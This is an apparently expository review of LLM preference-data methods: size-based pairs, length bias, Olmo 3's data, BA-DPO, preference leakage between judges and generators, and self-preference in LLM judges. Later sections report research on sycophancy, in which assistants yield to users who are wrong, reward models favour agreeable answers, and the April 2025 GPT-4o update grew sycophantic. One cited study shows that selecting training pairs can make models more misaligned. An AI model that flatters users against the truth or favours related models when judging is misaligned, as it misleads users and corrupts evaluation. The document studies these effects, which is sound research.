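The earlier calculation about judge bias assumed that a model's style shifts no more than the style of its training data. In this experiment, however, a difference of one heading in the data became a difference of 75 in the answers. The experiment is an extreme case, since only the number of headings consistently separated chosen from rejected answers. In ordinary data, quality also affects which answer is chosen. Still, a small difference in length or formatting may have a large effect if it appears in nearly every pair.

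The hypothesis also held at full scale. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected answers from many strong models and had GPT-4o score them, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. DPO raised the same 8B model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4 with the new pairs and to 63.0 with the original ones. The 0.4-point difference comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2; on the other ten benchmarks, which have known answers, both datasets raised the average from 61.7 to 66.1. The cheaper pairs were therefore as useful as the judged ones, and a judge's preferences can't explain the improvement.

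### What changes when a judge relabels the pairs

Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel the same Qwen answers, and its labels agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels had a slightly lower average score (62.9 against 63.4). It did better on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but worse on AlpacaEval 2, where its answers were about 200 characters longer.

The suggested explanation is that GPT-4o favoured longer answers when it relabelled the pairs, the model learned to write more, and AlpacaEval's length correction then lowered its score. A preference for longer answers would fit what other studies have found about LLM judges, and changing only a fifth of the labels was enough to lengthen the model's answers. The claim about the length correction is less convincing, because the correction should remove only the credit for extra length. If the score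 fell, either the correction was too strong or the answers were worse at equal length.

The size rule did not favour longer answers on average in this dataset. The chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. A few such failures can raise the average for the rejected answers even if the chosen answer is longer in most pairs.

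### Olmo 3's two kinds of pairs

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the everyday chat version of the model, which answers without reasoning at length first. The data covers about 260,000 prompts. Some pairs follow the size rule, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. For others, GPT-4.1 scored answers from a pool of models, much as GPT-4 had done for UltraFeedback. The data also includes 10,000 longer conversations in which the two versions differ only in the last reply.

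The judged pairs at first gave no better results than the data from OLMo 2, the previous generation, even though the team had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the answers. The team suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. It therefore made sure that every set of answers included some from weak models, and it used the worst answer as the rejected one. The table below shows the results for a 7B development model, with the last column recalculated from the published scores.

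| Preference data | Mean of nine tests | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2's data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| New judged pairs, first version | 55.4 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| With answers from weak models | 56.3 | 44.4 | 57.8 |
| With the worst answer as rejected too | 57.4 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Size-based pairs only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
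| Size-based and judged pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 | 61.7 |

The first version of the judged pairs beat OLMo 2's data by 12.3 points on AlpacaEval but was 1.7 points worse on the eight tests with known answers. The team noticed the problem because it looked at all nine tests; on AlpacaEval alone, the new pairs would have looked like a success.

Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best result, and Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds carry complementary information. That may be right, but four fifths of the combination's lead over size-based pairs on the eight tests comes from BIG-Bench Hard alone, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

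### The 100-token filter

Both kinds of pairs were biased towards longer answers. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in a fifth of the size-based pairs it was at least 564 tokens longer. Ettinger and colleagues say the judged pairs have this bias because LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the size-based pairs have it because larger models tend to write longer answers.

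For chat prompts and longer conversations, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. It did not apply the limit to subjects such as mathematics, because writing more helps a model on reasoning tasks.

The statistical model of a judge can be used to estimate what such a filter should do. In the earlier example, where a judge with $b = 0.5$ labelled two random answers, the chosen one led by 0.75 standard deviations in quality and 0.38 in length. If the answers are equally long, the lead in quality rises slightly, to 0.80, because length can no longer make the judge prefer the worse answer. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.3, matching the lengths lowers the lead in quality from 0.81 to 0.74, because longer answers tend to be better. In both cases, the filter removes the length signal and changes the lead in quality only slightly, so the main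 loss is the discarded data.

Ettinger and colleagues report that length control made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on length-sensitive tests, particularly MATH and AIME, two sets of competition math problems. They give no figures for these changes in their discussion of the trade-off. They also don't mention AlpacaEval there, so it is unclear whether length control raised or lowered the model's score from an LLM judge.

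The model may have scored lower on mathematics because its answers were shorter, not because it knew less. A model that doesn't reason beforehand has to do its working in the answer, and a shorter answer leaves less room for it. A test with known answers doesn't reward length itself, but it can still favour models that write more, because the extra working, unlike padding, helps them reach correct solutions.

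The team tried several limits on the difference in length and chose the best-scoring model for each. It then picked among these models by comparing performance with length and by running "vibe tests", in which staff read the answers and judge them informally. These tests almost always favoured the model with shorter answers, and the team deliberately put usability ahead of benchmark scores. Informal reading by a model's own developers is weak evidence that users would agree, especially when those developers want concise answers. However, the team did use human judgement at a stage where many teams rely on an LLM judge's score.

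The choice also seems to have helped later. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model performed better than the one that had started with higher scores, and its training was more stable. Ettinger and colleagues suggest this is because the 7B model could write at most 8,000 tokens per answer during that stage, and a concise model gets more done within that limit.

In the published results, DPO on the filtered data raised the 7B model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 21.8% after SFT alone to 43.3%. It also raised 17 of the other 19 scores, while two programming tests fell by about a point each. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, then raised MATH from 79.6 to 87.3 but lowered AlpacaEval to 40.9%. It also lowered AlpacaEval at 32B, from 69.7% to 59.8%, so a team that chose models by AlpacaEval would have stopped before this stage at either size.

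### Correcting the reward model or the loss

Counterfactual data augmentation is an alternative to filtering for dealing with length bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a form of it when they further trained their reward models on pairs in which the biased answer loses. The method takes few resources, works for any feature that a language model can exaggerate on request, and left overall performance on RewardBench steady. But the reward models still disagreed with people in almost a third of comparisons.

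Another remedy changes the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so long answers carry more weight. If training makes every token 1% more likely, $\log k(y)$ rises by about 5 for an answer of 500 tokens but by only 1 for an answer of 100. Length-normalized DPO divides each term by the number of tokens $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log k(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log k(y_l)\right)\right]$$

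Both answers in the example now contribute the same 0.01. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Tülu 3 found this version outperformed the original and reduced length bias.

The normalised loss doesn't change the labels, so if the chosen answer is usually the longer one, the model can still learn to favour longer answers. Geng and colleagues' closest comparison is with SimPO, which also averages over tokens but drops the reference model. On the same size-based pairs, SimPO scored 62.4 on average and 28.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 63.4 and 36.1 for DPO. Because SimPO changes two things, these differences don't isolate the effect of normalisation.

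### Giving the bias its own parameter

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, let the training process explain part of a label by the annotators' taste. The developer names a feature, such as being at least 1.5 times as long as the other answer. Let $\Delta\delta$ be 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Bias-adjusted DPO adds a term to the usual margin $u = \beta \log \big(k(y_w)/k(y_l)\big)$:

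$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(u + \theta\,\Delta\delta\right)\right]$$

The parameter $\theta$ measures how much annotators favour the feature, and training estimates it together with the model. It can be one number for everyone or vary by annotator. At the start of training $u$ is zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\theta = 0.8$, close to the value the method learned for length on a small model, a pair gets a weight of 0.31 if the long answer won and 0.69 if the short answer won. The weight is lower when the long answer won because the annotators' taste for length already accounts for much of that result.

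Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgments by 227 people on pairs of answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The "gap" in the table below is how much better the trained model predicts the annotators' choices when the answers differ in length than when they don't. A model that has learned the annotators' preference for longer answers should have a positive gap.

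| Training | Tokens per answer, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens per answer, 8B | Gap, 8B | Reward-model score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 289 | – | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| BA-DPO, one shared parameter | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 | 6.10 |
| R-DPO (fixed length penalty) | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| SamPO (equal number of tokens) | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 | 6.70 |

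BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused. R-DPO removed more, but its negative gap suggests that it trained the model to favour short answers. SamPO, which compares the same number of tokens from each answer, produced longer answers than DPO did. This supports the suspicion that equalising the weight of long and short answers isn't enough when the labels favour length.

The gap is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on a judge, but zero may not be the right target. Answers that differ greatly in length may also differ more in quality, which would make those choices easier to predict even for an unbiased model.

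Ferrara and colleagues summarise their results as showing no loss in judged quality. On the smaller model, BA-DPO and DPO had the same score from the Skywork reward model, but on the 8B model the score fell from 6.52 to 6.10. They point out that the 8B scores rise with length from one method to the next, so the drop may reflect only the shorter answers. That is a fair objection to the measure, but it also means that the experiment can't show whether readers lost anything.

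Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every annotator favours long answers, it is impossible to tell from the votes whether long answers are better or the annotators are all biased. Adding a constant to the reward of every long answer and subtracting it from every annotator's $\theta$ leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Someone therefore has to decide how much of a shared preference counts as quality. By default, the method starts from the reference model with $\theta = 0$ and tends to treat the shared preference as bias.

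That default is clearly right in another of their experiments, where they added random names as signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulated annotators who favoured women's names. DPO raised the probability that the small model would sign with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, while BA-DPO kept it to 0.55. Removing all of the preference for length would probably be a mistake, though, because many readers benefit from a longer answer, whereas the signature is of no use to them.

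BA-DPO also corrects only the features that a developer names. With R-DPO at its published strength, the small model's answers fell to 138 tokens, but its use of markdown rose above DPO's level. Ferrara and colleagues think the pressure shifted from length to formatting. The same could happen with any method that controls only length, including Olmo 3's filter.

### Pairs from only two models

All of Olmo 3's main size-based pairs come from the same two models, which creates a risk beyond length. If Qwen3 32B uses more headings than Qwen3 0.6B, nearly every pair will carry that difference. Curci and colleagues, in a study from October 2026, work out how strong such a signal is. Suppose the larger model's answers have a feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller model's with probability $p_r$. Someone who sees only this feature can guess which answer is the chosen one with accuracy

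$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 90% of the larger model's answers contain a list and 30% of the smaller model's do, guessing that the answer with a list came from the larger model is right 80% of the time, with a random choice when both or neither has one. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. If many models write the answers, the differences vary from pair to pair and may partly cancel out.

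They also argue that using a pool of models with an external judge can remove the signal completely. This assumes that the judge decides only by features that matter, such as correctness. A judge that prefers lists would reintroduce the signal, no matter how many models wrote the answers.

Curci and colleagues started with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which had answers written by many models and ranked by an LLM judge. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models. They then trained several small models with length-normalized DPO and scored them on tests with known answers. The gains below are in percentage points. The fourth column is the average for four trained models on seven tests, recalculated from the published results, and the last is for OLMo 2 1B on four tests.

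| Source of the answers | Chosen answer longer | Median difference in characters | Mean gain, four models | Gain, OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, LLM judge | 55% | 64 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

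The judged data did better than every single pair, including the one Olmo 3 used. Length explains at most part of this. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias but still did much worse than the judged data, and on OLMo 2 1B they did worse than the Qwen pairs.

Formatting is another candidate. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as boxed answers and bold type, could tell chosen from rejected answers. It scored 83% for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair of models, where chance is 50%. During training, models also learned to tell chosen from rejected answers far more accurately with single-pair data than with the judged data, but their benchmark scores hardly improved. This fits the idea that they were learning to recognise which model wrote the answer, but doesn't prove it, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences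 and retrain.

These results conflict with Olmo 3's own comparison and with Geng and colleagues, who found single pairs as good as judged data. The studies used different prompts, trained models and settings. Curci and colleagues mostly trained older or smaller models and had to use very low learning rates on single-pair data to avoid severe losses, which may have limited any gains. Olmo 3 is also less exposed to the problem because it mixes size-based pairs with judged answers from many models.

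In a final test, Curci and colleagues had nine models write the answers and used the models' benchmark scores, instead of a judge, to decide which answers to prefer. Compared with the average single pair, this improved the mean result for three of the four trained models, though results remained below those from the judged data. The whole benefit was on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Averaged over the four models, the gain on IFEval rose from 1.5 to 6.6 points, while the gain on the other six tests went from 0.2 to 0.1. IFEval was also one of the three tests used to rank the nine models, so the preferred answers came from models that were already good at following instructions.

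## When the judge is related to the model that made the data

A model trained on another model's answers picks up some of that model's style, such as its tone and layout. A judge from the same developer as the model that wrote the answers may favour that style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They point out that AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 to judge models trained on the output of GPT models.

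### Three parties and a score

The definition involves a generator $G$ that writes training answers, a student that learns from them, and a judge $J$ that scores the student. Leakage occurs when a related judge scores the student's answers $y$ higher than an equally competent but unrelated judge $J'$ would:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_J(y) \mid G \sim J\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[s_{J'}(y) \mid G \not\sim J'\big]$$

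The sign $\sim$ means "is related to". The generator and the judge may be the same model, or one may be a fine-tuned version of the other or trained on its output. They may also come from the same family, like two versions of GPT, in which case they usually share a design and much of their training data.

A judge that gives every model high marks would meet this condition if we took it literally. The experiments avoid this problem by having two judges compare two students. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from the base models, which had no earlier training on chat answers. The three models that wrote the answers also judged the students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

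Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - a_i}{a_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - a_j}{a_j}\right), \qquad a_i = \frac{w_{ii} + w_{ij}}{2}$$

with $a_j$ defined in the same way. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The two judges therefore disagreed about the winner. The average for GPT-4o's student is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's verdict is 19.9% above it. Gemini's verdict on its own student is 16.9% above that student's average, and the score is the mean, 18.4%. When the two students are about equally strong, the score nearly equals the gap between the judges in percentage points (here 18.3).

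A real difference in quality that both judges notice cancels out. But the score can't show which judge is biased, since one fair judge and one very biased judge could produce the same figure. Averages over the two benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Generators, which also judge | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
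| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

The size of the effect is uncertain, because rewording the judge's prompt moved the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. There is much less doubt that the effect exists, since the four pairs at the top of the table had positive scores on both benchmarks and with both students.

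### Relatedness, training method and the share of synthetic data

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues varied the link between generator and judge, and then the training method:

| Setting | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Judge's student wrote them, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Judge's student wrote them, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
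| Judge from the same series as the generator | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Judge from an older series of the family | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| DPO on pairs that the judge labelled | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Judge's answers as examples in the prompt, no training | −4.2 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

The effect was almost as strong after a second generation of training. This matters because a dataset's documentation may name the model that wrote the answers but not the model it learned from. The effect was weaker within a family. However, the judges from the older series, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also less capable, and noisier judgments would lower the score even if their preferences were the same.

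Li and colleagues also replaced some of the generator's answers with answers written by humans or by many other models. The score rose roughly in proportion to the share of answers that came from the generator, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

The judges apparently don't need to recognise their students' answers to favour them. Asked whether an answer came from its own student, each judge was right 41 to 53% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When asked to pick their student's answer from two, GPT-4o and Gemini again did about as well as guessing, and Llama was right only 29.8% of the time. But a small classifier trained on the students' answers could tell which of the three models had generated a student's training data 82.4% of the time, so the answers contain traces of the generator that a judge can respond to without identifying their source.

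### Why length control leaves the effect in place

Length control removes the part of a judge's preference that answer length predicts. In these experiments both judges compare the same two answers, so a shared bias towards longer answers shifts the win rates they give in the same direction and cancels out of the score. Length could raise the score only if the judges differed in how much they favoured longer answers.

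A rewriting test gives a better idea of what the judges respond to. Qwen3-8B rewrote the students' answers to remove one kind of feature while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Qwen removed the original style, 9.8% when it removed the formatting and 11.2% when it removed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that judges respond to superficial resemblance. That is probably part of the explanation, but any rewriting by a third model makes two answers more alike, and the test had no control in which Qwen only paraphrased them.

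### Generated, labelled and selected data

Most of this evidence concerns data that the related model wrote. In data curation, a judge more often labels or selects text written by others. GPT-4 did this for Zephyr and then also judged the resulting model. In a later, similar setup, one GPT-4 model labels the pairs and another is the judge for AlpacaEval 2. If the two share a bias, both $b$ and $b'$ in the statistical model are positive.

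The DPO experiment is Li and colleagues' only test of labelled data. They first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each labelled pairs of answers, and Li and colleagues used DPO to train one student on each judge's labels. The score was 5.2%, under a quarter of the figure for generated answers. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to pairwise training, which they expect to cause less memorisation than SFT. A simpler explanation is that, if both judges labelled the same pairs, the two datasets differ only where the judges disagree. The AlpacaEval part of the score, 2.7%, is also small enough to be chance.

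They did not test labels from one model with a judge from the same family. If the two reductions in the table multiplied, the score would be about 2%. That is a guess, but it suggests leakage through labels is too small to explain a gain of ten or twenty points on AlpacaEval. The leakage could still matter for the gains of about one point that Qi and colleagues reported.

Comparing the selected pairs with a random subset of the same dataset removes part of the problem, because the same judge labeled both. But the selection rule may still favor the pairs in which that judge's bias is strongest.

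Selection can pass on a trait when someone designs it to. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) measured how much more likely the chosen answer was than the rejected one under a small teacher model, with and without an instruction describing a trait. It kept the pairs for which the instruction widened this gap most. DPO on these pairs made all five students more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the instruction, than DPO on a random subset did. Four of the students were unrelated to the teacher. The pairs came from an existing dataset, so selection alone was enough to produce the effect. An ordinary judge's preferences are a weaker and less consistent criterion than a rule built for one trait.

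A judge's scores can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the text being scored. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, which were scored by a judge that had been given a preference for one animal. Training on the scores shifted the student's preference towards that animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The shifts were small, and the judge in these experiments was always a copy of the student's base model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another family. This effect should therefore matter little when GPT-4 labels data for a Llama or Mistral model.

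### A related model may simply be better

A judge may prefer its own answers, or those of a related model, because they are better. Models that judge well often write well too, so this preference alone is weak evidence of bias.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three people rated each answer on the same six criteria. The regression for judge $j$ is

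$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{family}} + \eta + \epsilon$$

where $\tilde S$ is the judge's score and $S$ the human one. The term $\delta_j$ allows for a lenient judge, $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge follows people, and $\eta$ adjusts for the criterion. The self-bias $\gamma_j$ is the bonus for the judge's own answers at equal human ratings, and $\lambda$ is the bonus for relatives. With $\beta_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$, a judge would give 0.65 to its own answer of quality 0.5 and 0.40 to someone else's.

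The real bonuses were far smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the difference between those two models' scores. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Adding length to the regression barely changed the estimates. The main weakness is that the human ratings agreed poorly after correction for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect). Noisy ratings correct only partly for quality, so a model that writes better answers can still appear biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and they got similar results when they replaced the human scores with other models' scores.

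*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures this bias by comparing only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each model judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in which the model picked its own answer both times, minus the share in which it picked a designated answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value, at 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at +0.226. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229. Eight models clearly favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and the average over all 20 was only +0.017.

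The subtraction doesn't seem to remove general tastes for style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline covers every pair of other models' answers, with each answer designated in turn, so it should equal half the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers' order is swapped, whatever the judge's taste. A judge that favours lists and writes many of them would still appear to favour itself. This matters less for data curation than it might seem, because a taste that shapes both what a model writes and what it rewards is the kind that leaks through the data.

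A judge's uncertainty can also be mistaken for self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will then often vote for its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own inferior answers with a baseline, how often it votes for other models' inferior answers to the same questions. On average, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experimental designs, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 points more than for other models'. The excess was 11.9 points for Qwen 2.5 32B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B, so self-preference does exist, though it is often overstated.

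For leakage, a judge's favour towards related models is more relevant. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured it by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four open model families compared those families' answers to 194 prompts, and no judge saw its own answers. Comparing how one judge treats different families mostly measures the quality of their answers, and this method made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased. Comparing how different judges treat the same family showed that Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4. Adding human verdicts to the analysis, for the prompts that had them, did not reduce the effect.

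The judge gave each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave tokens in answers from other families. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect, but familiarity would explain preference leakage well, since training on a model's answers should make a student's text more predictable to that model.

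### Changing the judge

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved an agent's instructions, not its training data. On the same 12 tasks, the gain was 0.069 with a judge from the original model family and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different family. Cui and colleagues' models also had a higher win rate when Claude judged them than when GPT-4 did. Neither comparison suggests that the related judge inflated the result, though 12 tasks is a very small sample.

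DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, looked for leakage in two small models that coach dental hygiene students and were trained on data written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of five judges met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the data. With only 200 test scenarios and no expert grades, they could have missed a modest bias.

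A judge from another company isn't necessarily independent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a leakage score near zero, so replacing one with the other would have changed almost nothing, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini often disagreed about the same students. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) found that image-captioning models that shared components or training data favoured each other, sometimes across developers. A gain that persists under a second judge is therefore more convincing when the two judges are known to disagree on other answers.

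Li and colleagues' design is a stricter test for labelled data. A developer has two such judges label the same pairs, trains one model on each set of labels, and has both judges compare the two models. If each judge prefers the model trained on its own labels, the difference between their verdicts measures how much of the judges' preferences the models learned from the labels.

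## Sycophancy in preference data and in GPT-4o

A second judge helps only if it lacks the first one's bias, and models and people share some biases, which may include a preference for agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them often gave way to users who were wrong. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. The researchers then looked for a preference for agreement in human votes.

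### What people's votes rewarded

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a collection in which crowdworkers had chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

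Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight of that feature is $\alpha_i$. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors in every version of the analysis, though not always the strongest. The votes also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. The regression controls for truthfulness only as labelled by GPT-4, so part of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for agreeing with users who were right.

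*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separated the two cases. A language model labelled each user's claim as valid or not and rated every answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Claims | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
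|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, so the overall preference for agreement is weak. Much of that preference also concerns claims that deserved agreement. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured answers that endorsed a mistaken view of a moral or personal matter. Some of these subgroups may contain little more than 100 pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain. Chatbot Arena's voters had written the prompts themselves, while Community Alignment used recruited annotators in five countries. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and picks the answer. The table fits that conjecture, although the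 collections differ in many other ways.

### Optimizing against a preference model

Sharma and colleagues then optimized answers against the preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A version of Claude 1.3 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked the best of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. When it had more answers to pick from, the chosen answer was less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model came to repeat users' mistakes more often, and it more often gave kinder feedback on texts the user claimed to like. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

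They also tested the preference model on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably overstates the model's bias toward agreement, because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model, while the bare corrections gave no detail.

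The theory in Shapira and colleagues' paper explains how one reward model can push sycophancy in both directions. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. The ideal solution to the RLHF problem reweights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of the others, the share changes by

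$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing answers get 1.65 times the weight of the others, the share of agreeing answers rises to 41%. If the other answers get the extra weight instead, it falls to 21%. For a model that agrees only 1% of the time, weighting in favor of agreement raises the share to just 1.6%, so a biased reward has little effect on a model that rarely agrees to begin with.

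Shapira and colleagues collected prompts that contained a wrong suggestion. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-reward answer from several the model wrote naturally made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Developers select answers the same way when they keep only the highest-scoring ones for training data, so the effect on sycophancy should also depend on which prompts they use.

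### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. It explained the decision first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data.

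Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

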